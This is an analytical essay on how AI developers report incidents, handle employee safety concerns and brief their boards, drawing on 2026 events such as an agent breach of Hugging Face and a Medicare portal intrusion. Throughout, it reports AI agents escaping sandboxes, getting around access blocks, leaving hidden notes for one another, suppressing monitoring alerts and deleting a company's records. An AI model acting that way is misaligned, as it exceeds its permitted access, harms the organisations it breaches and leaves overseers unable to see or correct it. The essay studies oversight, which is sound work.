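The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

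New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Neither state's definition depends on whether the developer has released the model, so both cover internal use.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the type of harm. Signatories have five days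 to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved.

The EU rules are weaker on internal use. They apply to models that a provider places on the European market, and the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Constantin noted in August that the reporting rules might therefore not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

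The Medicare breach was a real intrusion into a government system, but it probably would not have met California's definitions. Nobody died or was injured, nobody stole a model's weights, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth category comes closest, but although the agent got around the blocks on Medicare's website, there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. New York's law was not yet in force, but its definitions are largely the same, so the result would probably have been the same.

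The breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under EU law. But the agency described the impact as low, the portal held statistics rather than patient records, and the model was internal. A regulator would have had to decide whether the breach was serious given these facts before considering whether the EU had jurisdiction over a breach in Australia.

If each law had covered the breach and OpenAI discovered it on August 12, New York's deadline would have been August 15, the European code's August 17 and California's August 27. OpenAI's email of September 10 would have missed all three. But even a report on August 15 would have come 58 days after the breach, because the deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one occurred. A developer that searches its records less often therefore discovers fewer incidents and has fewer deadlines to meet.

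The reports also don't have to go to those affected. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 by writing to an office in California and never telling Services Australia. The law was designed to warn the state about catastrophes, which explains the gap, but victims of smaller incidents have to rely on the developer's goodwill to find out.

The US government tried to fill this gap on October 9. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit overseeing AI, demanded that AI companies report incidents, notify affected parties and fix the problem, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The mandate would have applied to Philadelphia's false tip, which the state definitions would almost certainly exclude, but Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

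### Whether the delays were justified

OpenAI's main defence is that investigation takes time. Its review covered billions of runs, and a company can't be expected to search that many in a week. This helps explain why it found the Medicare breach only in August, but it does much less to explain the four-week delay that followed, when the security team had already documented the breach. The email OpenAI eventually sent was five paragraphs long and offered a fuller briefing, so OpenAI could have sent it before finishing the investigation. Anthropic sent its July notices three days after identifying the incidents, though it had far fewer records to search and no breach on the scale of Hugging Face to handle at the same time.

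A better argument for waiting is that early notice can mislead, as Anthropic's did. In July the company described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this in September, after further analysis suggested that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and attributed them partly to its wish to publish quickly. Readers of the July report alone had too favourable a picture of the incidents for almost six weeks.

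But the July report's errors were mostly in its explanation of why the models had acted as they did. An organisation that has just suffered a break-in first needs to know when it happened, which systems and credentials the model reached, and whom to call. A developer can usually send those facts within days and explain the model's motives later. However, Anthropic wrote in its September summary that one model had deleted records at a target company, which the July report did not mention. If Anthropic had not yet established this in July, even the basic facts took longer than three days, and an early notice should state that it is incomplete.

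Waiting does not guarantee accuracy either. More than two weeks after notifying Georgia, Anthropic was still saying the data were normally available for a fee. Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026) reports that on October 26 the state said Anthropic had confirmed that Claude had not bypassed a paywall and that the data came from a free public hub. Talking to the people who ran the website would probably have cleared this up sooner than more work inside Anthropic.

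In the developers' defence, several of these disclosures were also voluntary. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing, and Philadelphia's police would probably never have connected a message in a spam folder with an AI company. Anthropic could have kept quiet about all of these incidents with little risk of discovery. It deserves more credit for disclosing them than Google does for confirming an incident that a newspaper had already reported.

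Punishing the companies that search hardest for incidents would be a mistake, because critics can count the incidents that Anthropic published but not those that another developer never searched for. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* already cites the Medicare, Philadelphia and Georgia cases. A rule requiring every developer to search its agents' records at fixed intervals, and to notify anyone affected within a few days of finding an incident, would remove much of the advantage of not searching. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had little excuse for knowing about the Medicare breach four weeks before Australia did.

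## How employees can raise a concern

Employees are often the first to know that a safety assurance is wrong. In May and June 2026, for instance, some OpenAI staff saw agents getting around the restrictions on their tests. An employee can take such a concern to a manager, a safety team, an anonymous reporting line, the board, a regulator or the press. On most of these routes, someone else can decide not to pursue it.

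OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on January 12. The table below shows what the policy offers an employee in California and what protection the state's SB 53 gives some staff.

| Route | Who receives the concern | Who can stop it | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The employee's manager | The manager | Company policy; SB 53 for some staff |
| Safety team | Colleagues who test models or review launches | The team's head, or an executive above them | Company policy; SB 53 for some staff, if the colleague has authority over the problem |
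| Anonymous line | The Compliance team | Compliance, with the experts it consults | Anonymity; company policy; SB 53 for some staff |
| Board | The Safety and Security Committee, if someone passes the concern on | Compliance or senior leaders | Company policy |
| Regulator | For example, California's attorney general | Only the regulator | Company policy; SB 53 for some staff; other laws in some cases |
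| Press | A journalist | Nobody at OpenAI, once the journalist has it | Very little in the United States |

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. If an employee alleges misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional violation of a safety policy, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to find out whether anyone broke a rule. If the employee reports a safety concern, such as a gap in testing or a failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, Compliance and experts on the subject assess whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

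The difference is understandable, because researchers disagree about safety all the time and a company can't treat every argument over a launch as wrongdoing. But an employee who thinks an assurance is false is making a factual claim. Suppose a researcher reports that agents have left a sandbox that the directors believe is isolated. If the head of research already knew and chose to continue, Compliance could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision and close the matter while the directors still believed the sandbox was isolated.

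Compliance can also pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy gives employees no way to reach that committee themselves. An employee could still write to a director, much as some executives did in 2023, but the policy includes no instructions for a director who receives such a letter.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy and recommended 13 changes. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy that any leading developer had published. The remaining gaps mostly affect concerns about senior leaders. AIWI found no way to appeal, no separate process for complaints about these leaders, and little explanation of how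 independent Compliance is from the executives.

### Anthropic and the developers that publish no policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes it as only part of a whistleblowing policy. An Anthropic employee who uses the published policy has to connect a concern to a specific commitment, whereas an OpenAI employee can report any good-faith concern that a model might cause harm. If Anthropic weakens or removes a commitment, its policy therefore covers less. Anthropic has removed most of its pause pledge, so an employee could usually no longer report a failure to pause as a breach.

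The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised employees a way to report concerns about the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, to one or more directors. This route bypasses one executive rather than management as a whole, but OpenAI's published policy has no equivalent.

According to AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published one by late January 2026, though they may have one internally. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google's Code of Conduct describes channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce, and that Google gave the institute further details in a survey. But outsiders can't tell whether a safety concern at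 Google DeepMind would reach a director. Employees may not know either. AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a dispute over what its former employees could say. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

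Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to do so. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew. But the clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it, because few people would risk that much money.

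According to AIWI, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic had also used these clauses, but removed them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, they also asked for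 an anonymous channel to the board and regulators, a culture that welcomes criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public.

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites the Washington Post, the whistleblowers claimed the agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. It isn't publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

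OpenAI has since met some of these demands. Its policy now says that employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company first. It also has an anonymous line, but Compliance decides whether safety concerns raised there reach the board. It has largely not met the demand about going public, since the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The policy's appendix for the European Union makes a few exceptions, such as when an employee has already reported a problem and nobody acted in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI researchers in Europe may therefore be freer to warn the public than those in San Francisco.

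### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside researchers.

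These conditions exclude many people and problems. An engineer who notices something odd while training models may not be responsible for safety incidents. An agent leaving notes for other agents, as some did at OpenAI in May, would hardly give anyone reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe as the law defines it. An employee who thinks a published assurance is false may do better to report it as a violation of SB 53, which also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

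The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is such a danger or violation. The company must send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and it must share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This is the closest thing to a guaranteed route to the board, because the staff who handle the reports may not decide that the directors don't need to see them. AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

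However, a quarter is a long time in AI development. Even if someone at OpenAI had used the channel on the day of the first warning in May, the company could lawfully have waited until after the breach of Hugging Face to give the directors the report.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report certain dangers from AI even if no law has been broken, which is roughly what the 2024 letter called for. AIWI noted in late January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it.

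Federal law can leave employees unprotected if they follow their employer's advice to report internally first. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report violations of securities law, does not protect employees from retaliation if they tell only their company and not the SEC. AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. It also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if more than 90% of whistleblowers start by reporting internally, that figure would be consistent with internal reporting being safer.

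### A warning that reached the decision-makers

Employees can also raise a concern with people who have the power to act and fail to persuade them. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in and around a secondary school and a family home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, the shooter had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees discussed the posts and that some urged senior management to contact the police, but management decided against it.

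OpenAI confirmed much of this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that its automated system had detected the account, human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police, and the company had banned it. It had not referred the account because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named the suspect, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI has since changed its referral rules, and The Logic quotes the company as saying it would now refer the original account.

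Outsiders know much less about how strongly the staff objected. The account of the internal debate comes from the Journal's anonymous sources. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, blocked the recommendations. OpenAI denies this (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI has refused to show it the conversations. In October OpenAI also challenged in court the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until someone independent reads the conversations,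 it is hard to say how clear the warning was.

OpenAI had reasons to be reluctant to report users to the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a later Journal report, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which investigators wanted to refer far more users than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI also pointed out that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The company had also declined to report a Texas teenager who acted out a detailed school shooting with ChatGPT, and as far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. The decision not to alert the police before the actual shooting was therefore harder than it now looks, though Altman has apologised for it.

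The case is about a dangerous user rather than a model out of control, but it exposes a weakness in OpenAI's reporting process. Compliance checks whether the right people made an informed decision. In June 2025 senior managers apparently heard the staff's concerns before deciding, so a further report to Compliance would probably have changed nothing. SB 53 was not yet in force, and Canadian police are not among the recipients it lists. A modest remedy would be to require managers to record their reasons when they overrule a safety recommendation, and to show these decisions to the board's committee regularly. A director could then have noticed that managers kept overruling the investigators, even if they might not have spotted this one user.

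### Going outside the company

An employee whose concern has been rejected internally may want to consult an outside expert, but this can be risky. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a congressman who drew that conclusion, while OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not reveal what they had shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a warning. Either way, a safety organisation is not an "outside authority" under OpenAI's policy, even though it might understand the problem better than a regulator.

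The last resort is to resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon did this on September 8, 2026, after working on training models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that his post had received more than 115 million views and that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested.

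Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make him right. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers tell one another in private. His resignation is therefore evidence about what people in these companies believe, but a director could not use it to check whether a particular safeguard works.

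The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may be more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Nobody can check his probability estimate, but he would know whether Anthropic had such a plan, and he had little to gain by saying it didn't. Anthropic's directors could have asked for the same assessment at any board meeting.

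Public warnings can still have an effect that internal reports rarely have. Within days of Coxon's post, the heads of rival developers publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. It is unclear how much of this was due to him, because the summer's incidents had already alarmed many people. A warning as general as his is fairly safe to publish because it contains no secrets. Outsiders could check a more specific claim, such as that a company never ran a test described in its system card, and the company would have to answer it, but the employee's proof would probably be confidential.

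## What information reaches the board

Few employees ever speak to a director. Directors mostly learn about safety from papers and briefings that executives prepare, and the executives rely on summaries from the teams that run the tests. At each step, someone has to shorten the material and decide what to leave out.

### From a test result to a committee paper

In an invented example, a team runs 3,000 tests of a model, and in 12 of them the agents reach the internet, which the design is supposed to prevent. The engineers can explain seven of the 12. The team's summary might read "network anomalies in 0.4% of runs, most of them explained". In the executive briefing this becomes "containment worked well, with minor anomalies under investigation", and in the committee's paper it is a green mark next to the word "containment". Nobody has told an outright lie, but the paper omits the five unexplained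 escapes, which a director would most want to hear about.

Some information is lost before anyone writes a report. Logs and monitors capture only the part of agents' activity that engineers set them up to capture. Agents may also interfere with monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general said OpenAI had discovered agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

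The team then writes up what the test was meant to measure. For a test of hacking ability, this is usually the share of tasks the model solved, so a message board on which agents help one another has no obvious place in the results. The team's leader decides whether to mention the message board, and may leave it out if they see it as a nuisance to fix.

Executives receive the next version of this information. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, assesses how capable the models are and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach. Doubts and disagreements are easy to lose at this stage, because executives have a schedule to keep and want a recommendation they can act on.

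*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed. No public evidence shows whether any director saw the emails.

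Executives also choose what the committee's papers cover. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent committee of the board in September 2024, company leaders were to brief it on safety evaluations of major model releases, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The full board would get "periodic briefings" on safety and security (HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza "indipendente"*). But OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July 2026, so no release would have prompted a briefing. Executives would have had to choose to brief the committee on it.

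A warning can be lost at each handover on its way to the board, and these losses compound. If it has a 70% chance of surviving each of three handovers, it has about a 34% chance of reaching the directors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that the warning arrives by at least one route to about 57%. The gain is smaller if both routes run through the same executive. The 70% figure is hypothetical, and a serious warning should be more likely to get through than a trivial one. It can also be less likely to, because whoever passes it on may have to explain why they didn't act sooner.

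### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

Executives may also mislead the board. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher, sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until late 2023. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), she said that Sam Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases lying outright.

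Toner's best-known example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She says that nobody told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. She also says that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

The ChatGPT launch is a fairly weak example because OpenAI presented the chatbot as a research preview, hardly anyone foresaw how popular it would become, and a board does not need to approve every release. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* also reports Toner's more serious claim that Altman often gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well the processes were working. Directors can't learn from Twitter that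 a safety review never took place, as they can with a product launch.

An early test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without the approval of a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. A director who knew of the joint board would naturally have assumed that it reviewed such tests. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

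OpenAI responded to Toner's interview by saying it was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board had also concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it. This finding is at least partly compatible with Toner's account, because directors who cannot trust what they are told about safety may be unable to do their job even if they have no particular complaint about a product.

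Several people who had worked with Altman testified under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified to concerns that he was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work. A nonprofit board that controls a fast-growing company depends on executives' candour more than most boards do, because it cannot use the share price or large investors to check what they tell it. In a video deposition shown to the jury, Toner said safety had become less of a priority as OpenAI added a for-profit company, Courthouse News reported.

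Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). If she is right, directors could have learned a lot by asking two executives the same question separately. But executives who want to keep their jobs have little reason to volunteer for such questioning.

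Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained to the board about Altman's management before the dismissal. Sutskever was a director himself, yet he testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that an expert witness, David Schizer, said a board cannot accept such conduct. Schizer answered on the assumption that Molo would prove these claims, so his answer is evidence about how boards should behave but doesn't show that Altman did what Molo alleged.

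OpenAI argued that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and to control it (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). This may well be true, but Musk's motives are weak evidence about whether directors got accurate safety information. A better reason for caution is that most of the witnesses who criticised Altman had fallen out with him, and several had discussed their complaints with one another in 2023, so their accounts are not independent. Still, two directors and two senior executives described similar problems under oath. The board probably received less accurate information than it should have, though Altman's intentions are harder to establish.

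### What the Safety and Security Committee knew in 2026

OpenAI's current committee has some advantages over the board of 2023. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman sat on the first version of the committee but left in September 2024, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported. He no longer judges the safety evaluations alongside the other directors, but people who work for him still prepare the briefings.

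The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is documented only from July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the incident and said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee".

No public document gives the date when the committee was first told about the agents' behaviour, but it must have been by July 21. The word "regularly" is a little odd if the briefings started only after the July 19 alert, but it may have described OpenAI's plans. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership throughout the response. It wrote only two things about the committee's role: that the investigation and repairs had been subject to review through OpenAI's usual governance processes, and that the committee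 provides independent oversight.

Directors could have learned of the problem from any of the three earlier warnings, which came in late May, on June 27 and after the server crash in early July. I would not expect most companies to tell a board committee about a crashed server, but a briefing on July 6 would have given directors a chance to ask about the next day's restart. They would probably still not have heard about the message board, because the leaders handling the incident did not know about it.

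OpenAI could settle this by publishing a list of what the committee heard and when, with the technical details removed. It has less reason than usual to keep that list secret because it has already published the agents' actions to the minute. If executives had failed to inform the committee before July 19, the committee was in the awkward position of overseeing a review of events that included that failure. The outside researchers' work did not cover OpenAI's internal reporting. The Chinese technology outlet CNMO reported on September 10 that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

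### How fast the board's calendar runs

Even a perfect summary can reach the board too late. The alert on July 19 came 54 days after the team's first observation on May 26. A board that meets every quarter has about 91 days between meetings, so that whole period could pass without one.

Suppose executives finish the board's papers 14 days before each quarterly meeting. Something staff notice on a random day then takes between 14 and 105 days to reach the directors, or about 60 days on average. The chance that it reaches them within 54 days is (54 − 14)/91, or about 44%. So even if everyone at OpenAI had relayed the May observation in full, a board on this calendar would more likely than not have read about it after the breach. OpenAI does not publish the committee's calendar, and the committee may well meet more often.

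The intrusion was much faster. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11 and had collected cloud credentials from several of the company's machines by 17:58, a little over 13 hours later. The whole attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November.

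A committee that met every week would probably still have missed the entire attack. Directors therefore cannot supervise an attack while it happens, and have to rely on staff who can stop it without asking them. In the 54 days before the alert, however, staff could have messaged a director without waiting for a meeting. A company could require staff to report any escape from a test environment to the committee's chair within a day, and leave routine results for the quarterly papers.

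It is hard to choose what should trigger such a message. A rule covering only breaches of other companies, which a cautious executive might prefer, would have produced nothing before July 20. If every blocked connection triggers a message, the chair will soon stop reading them. Agents reaching the internet when the design forbids it seems like a reasonable trigger, and it would have applied in May.

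### Who the safety teams report to

OpenAI changed the first part of the route that safety information takes to its board several times in 2026. In March, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety, which put at least one more executive between him and the safety teams.

In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, under Glaese. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) noted that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

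Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave serious reasons for the merger. He told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and that it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. A safety team outside research may hear about a dangerous experiment only after it has ended. Someone who understood model behaviour and worked with the people running the July tests might have recognised what the message board was.

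But the merger may also have removed an independent way for safety concerns to reach senior leaders. Glaese is now responsible both for making research progress and for saying when it is unsafe. If she decides that a concern does not justify a delay, her superiors may never learn that her safety staff disagreed. Nothing suggests that Glaese has suppressed anything, and the reorganisation came too late to explain the missed warnings of May and June. Wired reported the reorganisation on July 10, three days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests and the day before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines. A change of leadership that week may have made it harder for staff to know whom to tell about a problem.

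A second change is in dispute. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate leaders are responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to Jain. Constantin originally wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, and later acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

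Whether somebody considers the separate risks together matters more to a director than what the team is called. A model that is good at hacking may be much more worrying if it can also improve its successors. If each specialist finds the risk in their own area tolerable, Jain has to notice that the combination might not be. She may be well placed to do so, but she is one person with several other duties, and she reports to an executive who also has research to deliver.

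OpenAI could keep its safety staff close to research and still give Jain a regular private meeting with the committee, without Glaese, Chen or Altman in the room. Many banks give their chief risk officer a similar meeting. It would take a few hours a year and restore a second way for bad news to reach the committee. OpenAI may already do this, but it hasn't announced it.

### What an expert director can add

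Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, 2026. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models might threaten the people who create them.

In his statement, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of roughly 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects it to grow. He stressed that the estimates express his subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that produces stable estimates.

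An expert can ask better questions. If Christiano had been told that agents had misused an internal server, he might well have asked how agents in separate tests knew what the others had found. He could also recognise that a drop in alerts might mean weaker monitoring, which a director without technical training could easily miss.

However, expertise does not help directors if they never receive the report. A professor of machine learning already chaired the committee in May, and there is no sign that this brought the team's observation to the committee's attention. Christiano's contribution will depend on whether he can talk to researchers and read original records without going through the executives whose judgement he is supposed to check. He does not specify in his statement what access he has.

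Christiano's call for the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" is unusual for a new director, because companies often appoint respected experts partly so that outsiders will trust them. He was in effect telling people not to treat his presence as an assurance. This is a good standard, but outsiders can't yet apply it to most of what happens inside a developer. In November OpenAI announced outside assessors who would work within the company, but one critic said that none of them could read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

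Candour of this kind can also be used against a company in court. California's complaint against OpenAI and the Foundation quotes Christiano's warning about a catastrophic loss of control, attributing it to "current and former employees". Lawyers who notice this may advise other directors to write less and executives to send them fewer written warnings. A board that follows this advice will leave less written evidence for a court, but it will also have less information to act on.

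### Whether a board can follow operations

Executives might reply that no board could follow work in this much detail. OpenAI studied millions of runs for its technical report on the breach, and its directors have other jobs. Nobody could have expected them to discover a message board in a package server. Directors who tried to read everything would also get in the way of the people running the tests, and might mistake reading logs for overseeing the company.

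Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, cautions against regulating fast-changing AI systems through familiar models of oversight (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). He would rather maximise rapid disclosure, and worries that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. Researchers inside a company could likewise find reasons not to report problems if every report to the committee stopped a project.

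I think the reply is right about logs but wrong about incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint doesn't give the period, and the number depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. But a director could read a one-page note on each of 80 incidents in an afternoon. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's directors had this number before the attorney general did.

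Directors can also check the accuracy of summaries without inspecting the operations themselves. Suppose the committee picks ten incident records at random each quarter and compares them with what executives reported. If executives left out something important in 20% of cases, the chance of finding at least one omission is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If they did so in 10% of cases, it is about 65%. Knowing that any record might be picked should make executives more careful with all of them.

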